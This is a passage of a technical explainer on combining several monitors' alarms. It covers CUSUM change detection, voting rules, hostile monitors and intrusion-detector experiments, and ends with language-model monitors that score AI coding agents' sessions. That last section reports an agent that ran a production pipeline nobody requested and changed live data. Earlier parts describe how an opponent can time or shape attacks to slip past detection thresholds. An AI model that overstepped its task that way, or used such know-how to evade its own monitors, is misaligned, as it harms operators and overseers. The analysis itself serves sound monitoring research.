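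Resetting to zero matters because harmless readings lower the total by 0.5 on average. Without the reset, 10,000 harmless readings would leave the total near −5,000, and it would take about 10,000 readings during a hazard to bring it back to zero.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds only a little delay. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008), in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, give exact formulas for a signal that the monitor observes continuously. If the hazard shifts the signal by μ standard deviations and the threshold is b, then

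average delay = (2/μ²)(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)

average time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(eᵇ − b − 1).

With μ = 1, these give the following times. Both are longer when readings arrive one at a time.

| Threshold | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | about 99 |
| 6 | 10 | about 790 |
| 8 | 14 | about 5,900 |
| 10 | 18 | about 44,000 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold adds four units of delay and makes false alarms roughly seven or eight times rarer. The delay grows linearly because the total climbs at a steady average rate once the hazard has begun, here 0.5 per reading. The time between false alarms grows exponentially because, when there is no hazard, only a run of misleading readings can raise the total to the threshold. The probability of getting evidence that favours a hazard by a factor of eᵇ when there is none is at most e⁻ᵇ, so each extra unit of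 threshold makes such a run about e times rarer.

When false alarms are rare, the delay is therefore roughly

log(average time between false alarms) / I,

where I, the information per reading, is the average amount that each reading adds to the total during a hazard. With I = 0.5 and one false alarm per million readings, the delay is about 28 readings. Cutting false alarms to one per billion would add only 14 more.

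According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is close to optimal by the usual standard when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. For a given average time between false alarms, no other rule has a shorter average delay in the worst case, where the hazard begins at the worst moment and the readings before it are the least helpful.

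### Waiting for one monitor, several or all of them

With several monitors, each can keep its own CUSUM total. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) compares the main ways to combine them. The first-alarm rule acts when any total reaches the threshold. The k-th-alarm rule acts once k totals have each reached it, even if some have since fallen back. A voting rule acts when k totals are above the threshold at the same time, and it is called a consensus rule if k equals the number of monitors. The system can also add the totals and compare the sum with one threshold.

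A fair comparison gives every rule the same average time between false alarms. In the table below, that time is one million readings, and the three monitors are independent with I = 0.5. The table shows each rule's approximate delay, in readings, when the hazard changes the readings of one, two or all three monitors.

| Rule | Hazard reaches one monitor | Hazard reaches two | Hazard reaches all three |
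|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Second alarm | about a million | 28 | 28 |
| Two above the threshold at once | about 1,000 | 14 | 14 |
| All three at once | thousands | about 190 | 9 |
| Sum of the totals | 28 | 14 | 9 |

If a hazard shows up on every monitor, waiting for all of them to agree detects it sooner than acting on the first alarm. Three independent monitors rarely have high totals at the same time by chance, so the designer can lower each threshold from 13.8 to 4.6 without making the system's false alarms more frequent. But if the hazard shows up on only two monitors, the system doesn't detect it until the third raises a false alarm.

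Fellouris and colleagues prove that a voting rule that requires k monitors to agree has a delay of about log(average time between false alarms)/(kI), provided that the hazard reaches at least k of them. This is the shortest possible delay if the hazard reaches exactly k. Acting on the first alarm is therefore optimal for a hazard that reaches only one monitor, and waiting for consensus is optimal for a hazard that reaches all of them. Summing the monitors' totals is optimal in every case, but it requires the monitors to send their totals instead of a simple alarm. These results are asymptotic, meaning that the ratio between an optimal rule's delay and the shortest possible delay approaches one as false alarms become rarer.

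Extra monitors don't make the second alarm faster because it counts old alarms. Every monitor eventually raises a false alarm, and one from last month counts as much as one from a second ago, so the designer can't lower the thresholds. If alarms expire when the totals fall back, the rule becomes a vote. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that waiting until every monitor has alarmed at some point is asymptotically optimal if the hazard's start follows a known probability distribution, but not if the start is simply unknown. With a known distribution, false alarms have only a limited time to accumulate before the hazard begins.

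If the thresholds are fixed, waiting for more monitors always takes longer. Li and Huang (2024), in *Syndrome-based Fusion Rules in Heterogeneous Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, give the delay until k monitors are above their thresholds at once as approximately

s + ξₖ√s,

where s is the average time a total takes to climb to its threshold, and ξₖ reflects how much earlier or later than average the k-th fastest monitor tends to be. For three monitors with I = 0.5 and a threshold of 8, s is 16 readings, and ξₖ is −1.7 for the first monitor, 0 for the second and 1.7 for the third. The expected delays are about 9, 16 and 23 readings, so each further confirmation costs about seven. The k-th alarm can't come later than the moment when k totals are high together, so the formula is also a rough upper limit for the k-th-alarm rule.

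The same correction changes the comparison at equal false alarm frequency. When the hazard reaches all three monitors, the first alarm now takes about 19 readings, while two votes and three votes each take about 14. Requiring three votes is no longer faster than requiring two because it means waiting for the slowest monitor. This result fits a suggestion from earlier work, mentioned by Fellouris and colleagues, that if a hazard is sure to reach a certain number of monitors, requiring about half that number to agree may work better in practice than requiring them all.

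Other evidence suggests caution with the asymptotic results. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that in simulations these results become accurate only at "unreasonably low" false alarm rates. Fellouris and Moustakides (2012), in *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection*, add that consensus can do worse than a system in which every monitor sends a one-bit summary of each reading, especially when there are many monitors. They propose that each monitor send a short message whenever its evidence has moved up or down by a set amount. Under this scheme, the extra delay, compared with sending all the raw data, stays bounded however rare false alarms become.

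### Monitors that differ, and hazards that spread

Li and Huang also consider monitors of unequal quality. They weight each monitor's alarm in proportion to the information that monitor provides per reading. In one simulation, a hazard shifted the readings of four monitors by 0.35 standard deviations, of three by 0.75 and of another three by 1. An alarm from the weakest group counted about an eighth as much as one from the strongest. With a suitable threshold for the total weight, this rule outperformed both an unweighted vote and a vote among the three best monitors.

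A hazard may also reach the monitors at different times, as smoke does when it spreads through a building. Hadjiliadis and colleagues show that acting on the first alarm is then nearly optimal in the worst case, where only one monitor has seen the hazard so far and there is no point in waiting for a second. With n independent monitors and very rare false alarms, the delay exceeds the shortest possible by at most (2/μ²) log n. For μ = 1, that is about two time units for three monitors and nine for 100. Fellouris and Moustakides call this rule suboptimal, but they assume that the hazard reaches every monitor at once.

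Liu, Zhang and Xie (2017), in *Distributed Change Detection via Average Consensus over Networks*, simulated four monitors and compared the first alarm with the sum of the totals at the same average time between false alarms. The sum was better when the hazard reached all the monitors together, or reached one monitor first and the others after random delays averaging 20 readings. When those delays averaged 200 readings, the first alarm was better. Monitors that the hazard hasn't reached add only noise to the sum. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a partial remedy, in which a monitor sends its total only when that total is above a minimum level.

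All of these comparisons assume that the monitors' errors are independent, and voting depends on this assumption most. In the three-monitor example, consensus could use a threshold of 4.6 because three independent monitors rarely raise false alarms at the same time. If the monitors always erred together, the formula of Hadjiliadis and colleagues gives a false alarm about every 190 time units, instead of the one per million time units the designer expected. Hadjiliadis and colleagues leave the extension to correlated monitors open.

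### Faulty and hostile monitors

Fellouris and colleagues study the case where an opponent controls up to m monitors. The opponent knows when the hazard begins and sees all the honest monitors' readings. It keeps its own monitors' totals high to cause false alarms, or at zero to delay detection. A monitor whose total is stuck high or at zero because of an ordinary fault does no more damage than one the opponent controls.

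An opponent who controls one monitor can defeat the first-alarm rule by raising false alarms, or defeat consensus by keeping that monitor silent. If the opponent controls m monitors, a rule that requires votes from k monitors can work only if k is larger than m, so that the opponent can't trigger it alone, and if the hazard reaches at least k honest monitors, so that the opponent can't block it. The voting rule's delay rises to about log(average time between false alarms)/((k − m)I), because the opponent can supply m of the votes during quiet periods and only the other k − m protect against false alarms.

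Adding up all the totals fails too, because one hostile monitor can report an enormous number. Fellouris and colleagues therefore discard the m highest totals and add up the rest. If a is the number of honest monitors the hazard reaches, the delay is about log(average time between false alarms)/((a − m)I), so each hostile monitor lengthens the delay as much as losing one honest monitor would. The opponent causes this delay by having the hostile monitors report zeros, so that the m totals the rule discards come from honest monitors. Fellouris and colleagues conjecture that no rule can do better, but they don't prove it.

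Suppose one of six monitors is hostile and the hazard reaches the other five. At one false alarm per million readings and I = 0.5, waiting for the second alarm takes about 28 readings. Pooling the monitors' readings in three pairs and waiting for the second pair to alarm takes about 14. Requiring five votes, or using the sum of the monitors' totals without the highest, takes about 7. In simulations of six such monitors, the sum beat the five-vote rule, although their asymptotic delays are the same.

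With only three monitors, one of them hostile, the order is reversed. At every false alarm frequency, the second alarm beats two simultaneous votes, which beat the sum without the highest total. So the second-alarm rule, which gained nothing from extra honest monitors, is the best of the three for a small system that has to tolerate one bad monitor.

The number m can also count monitors that fail together. If four of seven AI monitors use the same underlying model and could all miss the same attack, a designer who sets m to 1 underestimates how many could fail at once.

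### When waiting pays

An operator often can't change the monitors' thresholds and has to decide after a first alarm whether to act or wait for confirmation. Waiting helps only if the wait plus the response time is shorter than the time from the first alarm to the harm. If harm comes 12 seconds after the first alarm and the response takes 5, the wait must be under 7 seconds. With a 10-second wait, the response would come too late for every such hazard. The same limit applies to hospital alarms that sound only after a reading has stayed abnormal for some seconds, earthquake networks that wait for a fourth station, and a self-driving car that paused for one second to confirm a hazard.

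If the harm grows gradually, the operator can compare what the wait saves with what it costs. Let p be the probability that the first alarm is true, w the length of the wait in seconds, q the share of false alarms that the wait clears, c the cost of acting on a false alarm and r the harm that a real hazard adds per second. Assume for now that the wait never clears a real alarm. Waiting pays when

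q(1 − p)c > prw.

The left side is the expected harm avoided by clearing false alarms, and the right side is the expected extra harm from waiting when the alarm is true. Suppose 10% of first alarms are true, a 10-second wait clears 60% of false alarms, and each false alarm does 1 unit of harm. Waiting then avoids 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54 units of harm per alarm and adds 0.1 × 10 × r = r units, where r is the harm each second of delay adds when the alarm is true. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if r is less than 0.54, or about half the harm of a false alarm.

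The limit falls quickly as first alarms become more reliable. If half of them are true, waiting is worthwhile only below 0.06 per second. In the earlier example, where one case in 1,000 was a hazard, only 1.6% of a single monitor's alarms were true, so the limit would be about 3.7 per second. Even when waiting is worthwhile, most of the remaining alarms may be false. In the 10% example, about 22% of the alarms that remain after the wait are true.

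Waiting for a second monitor may bring no net benefit if that monitor sometimes dismisses real hazards. If it dismisses a share v of them, and each dismissal adds a loss of H, the condition for waiting becomes q(1 − p)c > p(rw + vH). Suppose H is 100 and the second monitor wrongly dismisses one real hazard in 20. These misses add an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 per alarm, which nearly cancels the saving of 0.54. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the harm grows by less than 0.04 per second.

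Acting as soon as the confirmation arrives raises the limit instead. If the second monitor takes 10 seconds to clear a false alarm but confirms a real hazard in 4 seconds on average, only those 4 seconds count toward the extra harm. With no wrong dismissals, the limit rises from 0.54 to 1.35 per second.

Often the harm is sudden but its timing is uncertain. The term rw is then replaced by H times the share of real hazards that the system could have stopped by acting at once but can't stop after the wait. With H at 100 and the other figures unchanged, a 10-second wait is worthwhile only if it makes the response too late for fewer than 5.4% of real hazards. The average time to harm isn't enough to check this, because a few fast hazards can push the share above that limit even when the average is long.

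Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a more general solution that Shiryaev found in 1963. Each step of delay after the hazard begins adds a penalty of one unit, and a false alarm adds a fixed number of units. After each reading, the system compares the expected penalty for alarming now with the expected penalty for waiting another step, including whatever follows. If the hazard is equally likely to begin at each step, the best rule is to alarm once the probability that it has begun passes a fixed threshold. Unlike a system with a fixed 10-second wait, this one can stop waiting as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

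### Holding the action while the system waits

Shiryaev's problem has only two options, raising the alarm and continuing to watch. Many systems have a third option, a reversible hold, in which the system pauses the suspicious action while it seeks confirmation, then either releases it or blocks it for good. For example, the system might hold the coding agent's branch-deletion command until a second monitor has checked it. The designer has to decide in advance whether a held action goes ahead or stays blocked if the second monitor crashes.

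Every first alarm, true or false, also incurs the cost of a hold. Suppose that in the 10% example a 10-second hold costs 0.1, a tenth as much as acting on a false alarm. The table shows the average cost per first alarm, including false alarms, holds and the harm added during the wait. It assumes that the second monitor never dismisses a real hazard.

| Harm added per second | Act at once | Wait without a hold | Hold that stops all harm | Hold that stops 80% of harm |
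|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.36 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

Waiting without a hold leads to slightly less loss when the hazard is slow, but when it is fast, a hold avoids most of the loss that makes waiting unattractive. A hold that stops all harm is better than acting at once if it adds less loss than the 0.54 that confirmation saves, and better than waiting without one if it adds less loss than the harm it prevents. A hold that lets a fifth of the harm through becomes worse than acting at once when the harm grows by more than 2.2 per second.

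Short delays add up when first alarms are common. The any-alarm rule in the earlier example raised about 14,350 alarms in 100,000 cases, and holding each for 10 seconds would add about 40 hours of delay in total. The effects of some holds also can't be fully reversed. A paused deletion can resume with nothing lost, but a delayed payment may miss its deadline, and a vehicle that stops in traffic may create a new hazard.

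### Hazards that are unfamiliar, brief or adaptive

CUSUM requires an assumption about what readings look like during a hazard, and a wrong assumption can seriously delay detection. The monitor in the numerical run was designed for a shift of 1 and added x − 0.5 for each reading x. If the real hazard shifts the average by only 0.4, each reading lowers the total by 0.1 on average, and the monitor will probably detect nothing for a long time. A monitor designed for a shift of 0.5 would add 0.5x − 0.125 instead. Its total would rise during the smaller hazard, and for a shift of 1 its delay would be only about a third longer than that of a monitor designed for that shift. Designing for the smallest hazard that matters is therefore often safer.

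Another method estimates the size of the hazard from the readings themselves. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, under certain conditions, this achieves the same asymptotic delay as knowing the size in advance. But the monitor has to store past readings, because it can no longer update a single total. At moderate false alarm frequencies, a monitor designed for the least favourable hazard can do significantly better than this method.

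The standard theory also assumes that a hazard continues once it begins. A hazard that shifts three readings by 1 and then stops raises the total by only 1.5 on average, well short of a threshold of 4. For brief hazards, Veeravalli and Banerjee suggest measuring how often the system detects them while they last. A short average delay is weak evidence that the system detects hazards in time if many of them end before the alarm.

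An intelligent opponent can exploit any of these assumptions. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite Moustakides's result that the worst-case standard under which CUSUM is optimal allows for an opponent who watches the readings and begins at the worst moment for the detector. But the standard doesn't account for an opponent who changes behaviour after beginning. An intruder who knows that the system waits 10 seconds for confirmation can try to finish in nine, and one who knows the CUSUM formula can keep the average shift below 0.5, so the total tends to fall back to zero.

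## Experiments that replay network traffic to intrusion detectors

Every rule for combining alarms depends on how often the monitors err. For computer break-ins, researchers often measure this by recording network traffic, adding their own attacks and replaying the result to several detectors. Because they know which traffic is hostile, they can count the misses and false alarms that each rule would have produced on the same cases.

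Intrusion detection systems are programs that examine activity on a network or computer and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack. Some only notify an analyst, while others also block the traffic.

### Why signature and anomaly detectors disagree

*Data Fusion and Cost Minimization for Intrusion Detection* (Parikh and Chen, 2008) describes the two traditional kinds of intrusion detector. A signature detector compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks, so it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Broader descriptions would catch more variants but raise more false alarms. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks, but it also raises false alarms because legitimate users often do unusual things. If the training data contain an intrusion, the detector may learn to treat it as normal.

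*A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (Silva, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged attack on which the two kinds of detector disagreed. A worker on a test network opened a disguised program, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine through a port normally reserved for encrypted web traffic. A signature rule raised an alarm because the traffic on that port wasn't web traffic. An anomaly detector and a classifier trained on past attacks both rated the connection normal. All three raised alarms only when the attacker began scanning the network for other machines, so a majority rule would not have raised an alarm until then.

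Sometimes combining detectors gains little because they all miss nearly every attack. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) tested two widely used detectors on recorded traffic from the Neris botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Suricata, which relies on signatures, caught none of 646 instances of malicious traffic, and Zeek, which checks whether traffic has the expected structure, caught 14. Neither raised a false alarm. A rule that raised an alarm whenever either detector did would have caught only 2% of the malicious instances.

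Combining rules also matter inside a single detector. Gu and colleagues give the example of Polygraph, a program that writes signatures for computer worms. Its signatures raise an alarm only if a message contains all of several text fragments, which is an AND rule. If one fragment appears in all the samples Polygraph learned from but not in every copy of the worm, the signature misses the copies that lack it.

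### Three detectors on a university's web traffic

For their own experiment, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 minutes of web traffic, about 5 million packets, at Georgia Tech's College of Computing. They used half the recording for training and injected web attacks into the other half with tools such as libwhisker, a program for probing web servers. The base rate of attacks was 0.00082, or about one in 1,200.

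Gu and colleagues ran three detectors. Snort looks for known attack signatures. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets and flags packets with unusual contents. NetAD examines 48 bytes at fixed positions and adds up how unusual their values are. Across several data sets, the likelihood ratio outperformed combination rules including AND, OR, majority voting and weighted voting.

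On the university traffic, an alarm from PAYL alone deserved higher priority than alarms from both Snort and NetAD without one from PAYL. A majority rule would act only on the second, less suspicious pattern, as in the earlier example of one good monitor and two weak ones. This can happen when one detector catches so many attacks that the lack of an alarm from it is strong evidence that there is no attack.

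That ranking depends on the injected attacks. PAYL may do well against a tool that sends strange-looking requests, but if an attacker fills each request with ordinary text, the lack of a PAYL alert could be much weaker evidence that there is no attack. An operator who used the ranking on another network would be assuming that attackers there behave like the tools Gu and colleagues chose.

Silva and colleagues gave their anomaly detector the opposite priority. Their system combines the three verdicts into a severity score that rises as more detectors agree, but it issues no alert when only the anomaly detector raises an alarm. This rule may suit their detector, which they configured on the assumption that 22% of its training data were anomalous. However, they did not compare the rule with any other, and it prevents the system from alerting on a new attack that only the anomaly detector flags.

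### Pairs of detectors and a shortage of harmless requests

Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared the any-alarm and unanimity rules for 36 pairs of detectors. They planted realistic weaknesses in three web applications and attacked the applications using SQL injection, which inserts database commands into the text sent to a website. On average, acting on either alarm raised the detection rate by about 60% compared with a single detector, and reduced the share of harmless requests correctly let through by about 10%. Requiring both alarms had roughly the reverse effect.

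Pairs that combined different kinds of detector did best. GreenSQL, which watches the commands that reach the database, caught 12%, 63% and 100% of the attacks on the three applications. Snort, which watches the network, caught 59%, 100% and 50% with custom rules and none with only its standard rules. Neither GreenSQL nor the customised Snort raised a false alarm, so acting on an alert from either one seemed to have no downside.

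But the experiment included only 222 harmless requests. A detector that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 1.3%, or about 13,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. In two of the three applications, attacks outnumbered harmless requests. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of detector catch different attacks, but it provides very little evidence about how many false alarms the any-alarm rule would raise on a busy website.

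### Eight detectors at a water plant

Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of rules for combining detectors in *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection*. They used recordings from two test facilities, a water treatment plant called SWaT (36 attacks) and a water distribution system called WADI (14 attacks). The eight anomaly detectors had all learned only from normal operation. MinMax, for example, flags a sensor reading outside the range seen in training. Invariant checks conditions such as "if the water level is rising, the inlet valve must be open", and Gradient looks for sudden rises and falls.

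The table shows the SWaT results for these three detectors and the combining rules. The last two columns show the results after Wolsing and colleagues adjusted four of the detectors' alarms for timing.

| Detector or rule | Attacks found | False alarms | Attacks found, adjusted | False alarms, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant alone | 30 | 217 | 13 | 10 |
| MinMax alone | 23 | 9 | 24 | 1 |
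| Gradient alone | 25 | 64 | 26 | 2 |
| Any alarm | 33 | 160 | 32 | 40 |
| At least 2 of 8 | 30 | 68 | 29 | 15 |
| At least 3 of 8 | 26 | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| At least 4 of 8 | 17 | 34 | 16 | 6 |
| At least 5 of 8 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| All 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Fitted weights | 29 | 11 | 28 | 6 |

Before the adjustment, MinMax alone found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than the four-alarm rule, which Wolsing and colleagues call a majority. A majority beats any single monitor when the monitors are identical and independent and each catches most hazards. But these eight differed greatly in quality, and some caught fewer than half of the attacks.

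The any-alarm rule raised fewer false alarms than Invariant did by itself. This was possible because Wolsing and colleagues counted each unbroken stretch of alarm as one, and as false only if it didn't overlap an attack, rather than judging each moment separately. When several detectors alarm close together, their alarms can merge into one stretch or join one that overlaps an attack. The eight detectors raised 373 false alarms separately and 160 under the any-alarm rule.

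The vote with fitted weights found nearly as many attacks as the two-alarm rule, with about a sixth as many false alarms. MinMax had enough weight to raise an alarm alone. PASAD, another of the eight detectors, had a negative weight, so its alarms counted as evidence against an attack. But Wolsing and colleagues fitted and tested the weights on the same attacks, to show how well a weighted vote could do. An operator who has never seen an attack on the plant can't fit weights this way.

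### Adjusting for time, and testing on another plant

Counting simultaneous alarms works poorly when detectors respond to different stages of an attack. One may alarm at the start and another several minutes later, so they don't trigger a rule that requires two alarms at once. Wolsing and colleagues therefore extended each MinMax and Gradient alarm by a minute. They also ignored Invariant alarms that lasted ten seconds or less and momentary alarms from another detector, TABOR.

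The ten-second requirement cut the two-alarm rule's false alarms from 68 to 15 but caused it to miss one attack. For Invariant alone, it removed 207 of 217 false alarms but also 17 of the 30 detections. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that many of those detections were random short alarms that happened to fall during an attack. If so, the original figure of 30 overstated Invariant's performance.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the scoring, because a longer alarm is more likely to overlap an attack and be counted as a detection instead of a false alarm. Wolsing and colleagues also chose the adjustments after studying how the detectors behaved during the SWaT attacks, so the adjustments might help less at another plant.

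To find out whether a combining rule still works at a different plant, the researchers fitted rules to one plant's attacks and tested them on the other's. The detectors learned the new plant's normal behaviour, but the rule for combining their alarms stayed the same. Each cell below gives attacks found, then false alarms.

| Combining rule | Tested on SWaT (36 attacks) | Tested on WADI (14 attacks) |
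|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the same plant | 28, 6 | 11, 2 |
| Weights fitted to the other plant | 18, 11 | 10, 2 |
| Neural network trained on the other plant | 27, 18 | 11, 3 |
| Table of alarm patterns from the other plant | 20, 17 | 11, 6 |
| Simple count of alarms | 25, 7 | 7, 2 |

The simple count required three alarms on SWaT and four on WADI. On WADI, weights learned on SWaT detected three more attacks than the count, with no more false alarms. Weights learned on WADI did worse than the count on SWaT, detecting fewer attacks and raising more false alarms. The reason for this asymmetry is unclear. SWaT had more attacks to learn from, but limiting the training to its first 14 attacks made little difference.

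The table of alarm patterns is close to Gu and colleagues' method. It raises an alarm for any pattern that occurred more often during attacks than during normal operation. This is a likelihood-ratio rule that treats a missed moment of attack and a false alarm of the same length as equally bad. On SWaT it was clearly worse than counting to three. Such a rule is the best possible if its estimates are right, but these estimates came from 14 attacks on a different plant and may be wrong.

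### Judging detectors by the cost of their errors

Neither "33 attacks and 160 false alarms" nor "23 attacks and 9 false alarms" is better until someone compares the harm of the two errors. Ulvila and Gaffney, writing in the journal of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that buyers should judge detectors by expected cost. With costs measured in false alarms, the expected cost per session is

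(1 − p)f + Cp(1 − d),

where p is the base rate, f the false alarm rate, d the detection rate and C the number of false alarms as bad as one miss. They reject a popular alternative, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. That area stays the same whatever the values of p and C, although a detector's usefulness depends on both.

A detector with a low detection rate can still reduce expected cost. Ulvila and Gaffney considered one that never raises a false alarm and assumed that it catches only 30% of intrusions. Adding it to their main detector, and acting when either raised an alarm, cut the expected cost per session from about 0.009 to 0.0065. If fewer than about one session in ten million were an intrusion, it would be best to act only on the weaker detector's alarms.

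The same reasoning can be used to choose a rule at the water plant. Before the timing adjustment, MinMax alone was the best of the single detectors and counting rules if a missed attack was as bad as one to eight false alarms. The two-alarm rule was best between about 8 and 31, and the any-alarm rule above 31. After the adjustment, the any-alarm rule was best above about 8. An operator who considered a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should therefore have switched from the two-alarm rule to the any-alarm rule, even though the attacks were the same and a miss was still considered just as bad.

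Parikh and Chen trained separate classifiers on three kinds of information about each connection: basic facts such as its duration, statistics about similar recent connections, and its contents. Their system combines the scores for each type of traffic, then sets the threshold for each type to minimise the total cost of errors on past data. If a score is an accurate probability and a false alarm costs twice as much as a miss, the threshold should be two-thirds. Under Ulvila and Gaffney's assumption that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.2%. An operator whose costs change can move the thresholds without retraining the classifiers.

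They tested this on more than five million connections from the simulated military network that also supplied Ulvila and Gaffney's base rate. Combining the three kinds of information cost less than using any one of them or giving all three to a single system. Adjusting the thresholds reduced the cost significantly further.

Those results came from dividing the connections at random into training and test sets. With the official division, in which the test traffic differs from the training traffic, the cost per connection was much higher, though still lower than in any other published result that Parikh and Chen found. A random division lets a system train on some connections from the same attacks that appear in the test set. The official figure is probably the better guide to performance on a network whose traffic keeps changing.

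### Weighted votes and alarm budgets in 2026

Researchers still use old recordings. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines detectors that analyse records of activity inside computers. It tested its method on data from 2018 and 2019. *UNAD+* (2026) compared majority and weighted voting on CICIDS2017, a collection from 2017, and NSL-KDD, a revision of the data Parikh and Chen used.

In *UNAD+*, the plain majority vote tied on 15.1% of cases in CICIDS2017, and the system treated every tie as harmless. Wolsing and colleagues' four-of-eight rule instead raises an alarm on ties. At the water plant, raising an alarm on ties caught three more attacks and produced 18 more false alarms before the adjustment.

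Weighting the votes removed the ties but changed the overall scores only slightly, a much smaller gain than Wolsing and colleagues got from fitted weights. *UNAD+* weighted each detector by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. This may be one reason for the smaller gain, because a detector's alarm then carries the same weight as its silence, whereas the likelihood ratio gives each its own weight.

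Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, started from the number of false alarms that analysts can handle. Canale simulated a large company with about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. Signature rules, any one of which could raise an alarm, found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day, or about 1.1% of events. Algaith and colleagues' 222 harmless requests were too few to rule out that rate. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the rules found 1% of the attacks.

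Canale's alternative keeps a running risk score for each person, device or service. A suspicious signal with weight w changes the score as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − w).

A signal gets less weight if its rule fires often, and the risk score halves every six hours. Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the score from zero to 0.75, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.7. If they come six hours apart, the score reaches only 0.625. The method therefore works like a two-alarm rule in which alarms count for less as they age. It detected 49% of the attacks with at most ten false alarms a day.

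The risk score also used signals that the signature rules lacked, so the comparison isn't purely between rules. Still, it leads to a different recommendation from Algaith and colleagues' experiment, in which acting on any alarm looked attractive. With hundreds of thousands of events a day, even a 1% false alarm rate overwhelms the analysts.

Canale regards the simulation as a best case because it records every part of the company's systems. On one real set of login records, Canale's methods found the staged attacks within the budget only once. Rules tuned to the known types of simulated attack made two-thirds fewer detections on types Canale wrote afterwards.

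Testing on a working network would avoid the need to stage attacks, but nobody would know for certain which traffic was hostile. Asad and Gashi (2021) compared how Snort and Suricata responded to the same real traffic. Such a comparison can show how often two detectors disagree, but to measure how many attacks they miss, someone must also find the ones that neither flagged.

### Alarms that come too late

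Ulvila and Gaffney count an intrusion as detected only if the alarm comes before any damage, and assume the response is immediate and effective. Replay experiments usually don't check either condition. Wolsing and colleagues counted an attack as found if an alarm overlapped it, even near the end of the attack. Their ten-second requirement delays every alarm that Invariant contributes, but the delay doesn't appear in the number of attacks found.

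Silva and colleagues' system groups traffic into 60-second windows before its detectors give a combined verdict. An attacker who gains control of a machine early in a window may have most of a minute before the first alarm. Defenders might still have time to respond to a slow theft of files, but they would be too late to stop a command that wipes a disk.

Scoring for speed can favour a rule that raises more false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) tested two monitors that watch robots for failures, using a score that rewards early warnings and penalises false ones. In one test with 75 failed and 75 successful runs, acting on either alarm caught 62 failures and raised 21 false alarms, while waiting for both caught 41 failures and raised 6 false alarms. Acting on either alarm scored better across all four settings.

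Researchers could score recorded intrusions in a similar way if they noted when each attack began to do damage and counted only alarms that left enough time to respond. They would still have to assume how the attacker would react, because a recorded attack continues unchanged after the alarm.

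## Experiments that combine the suspicion scores of AI monitors

Most of the rules tested on intrusion detectors combine alarms, so they count a borderline alarm the same as a strong one. AI monitors allow a finer comparison because they produce scores, which become alarms only when someone chooses a threshold. Such a monitor is often a language model that reads what another model has written or done and scores how suspicious it looks, for example as a probability or on a scale from 1 to 10. Other monitors, called probes, calculate the score from the internal activity of the model being monitored.

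Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports how 16 language models rated the severity of 2,904 sessions of AI coding agents. The lab prefers ratings to yes-or-no verdicts partly because they let each operator choose a threshold. An operator with time to review only 50 sessions can also pick the 50 with the highest ratings.

The table shows how differently seven models scored the same two sessions, along with the mean and maximum scores. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production pipeline, which changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, a minor lapse because tokens of that type are public.

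| Model | Unrequested production run | Public token saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Maximum | 7 | 7 |
| Apollo's reference score | 8 | 2 |

The maximum is 7 in both sessions, so no threshold on the maximum can separate them, but a threshold of 5 on the mean does. If each model instead raised an alarm at 7 or above, the any-alarm rule would flag both sessions and a majority rule would flag neither. Apollo Research chose these sessions to illustrate disagreement, so we can't use them to estimate how often the mean has this advantage.

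### Maximum against mean

Taking the maximum score is the same as the any-alarm rule, because the maximum passes a threshold exactly when at least one monitor's score does. Likewise, taking the minimum is the unanimity rule, and taking the median of an odd number of scores is the majority rule. The mean matches none of these rules, because it also depends on how far each score is from the threshold.

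If the scores are logarithms of likelihood ratios and the monitors err independently, ranking cases by their mean score is the best possible rule, because the mean is the sum of the evidence divided by the number of monitors. Ratings and probabilities are on other scales, so averaging them only approximates this rule.

Suppose three independent monitors give harmless cases scores that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator allows a false alarm rate of 1%. A monitor used alone needs a threshold of 2.33. The mean of three scores varies less, so its threshold can be 1.34. A case with scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 would pass each monitor alone, but its mean of 1.67 raises an alarm. Harmless cases commonly get one moderately high score but rarely get three together.

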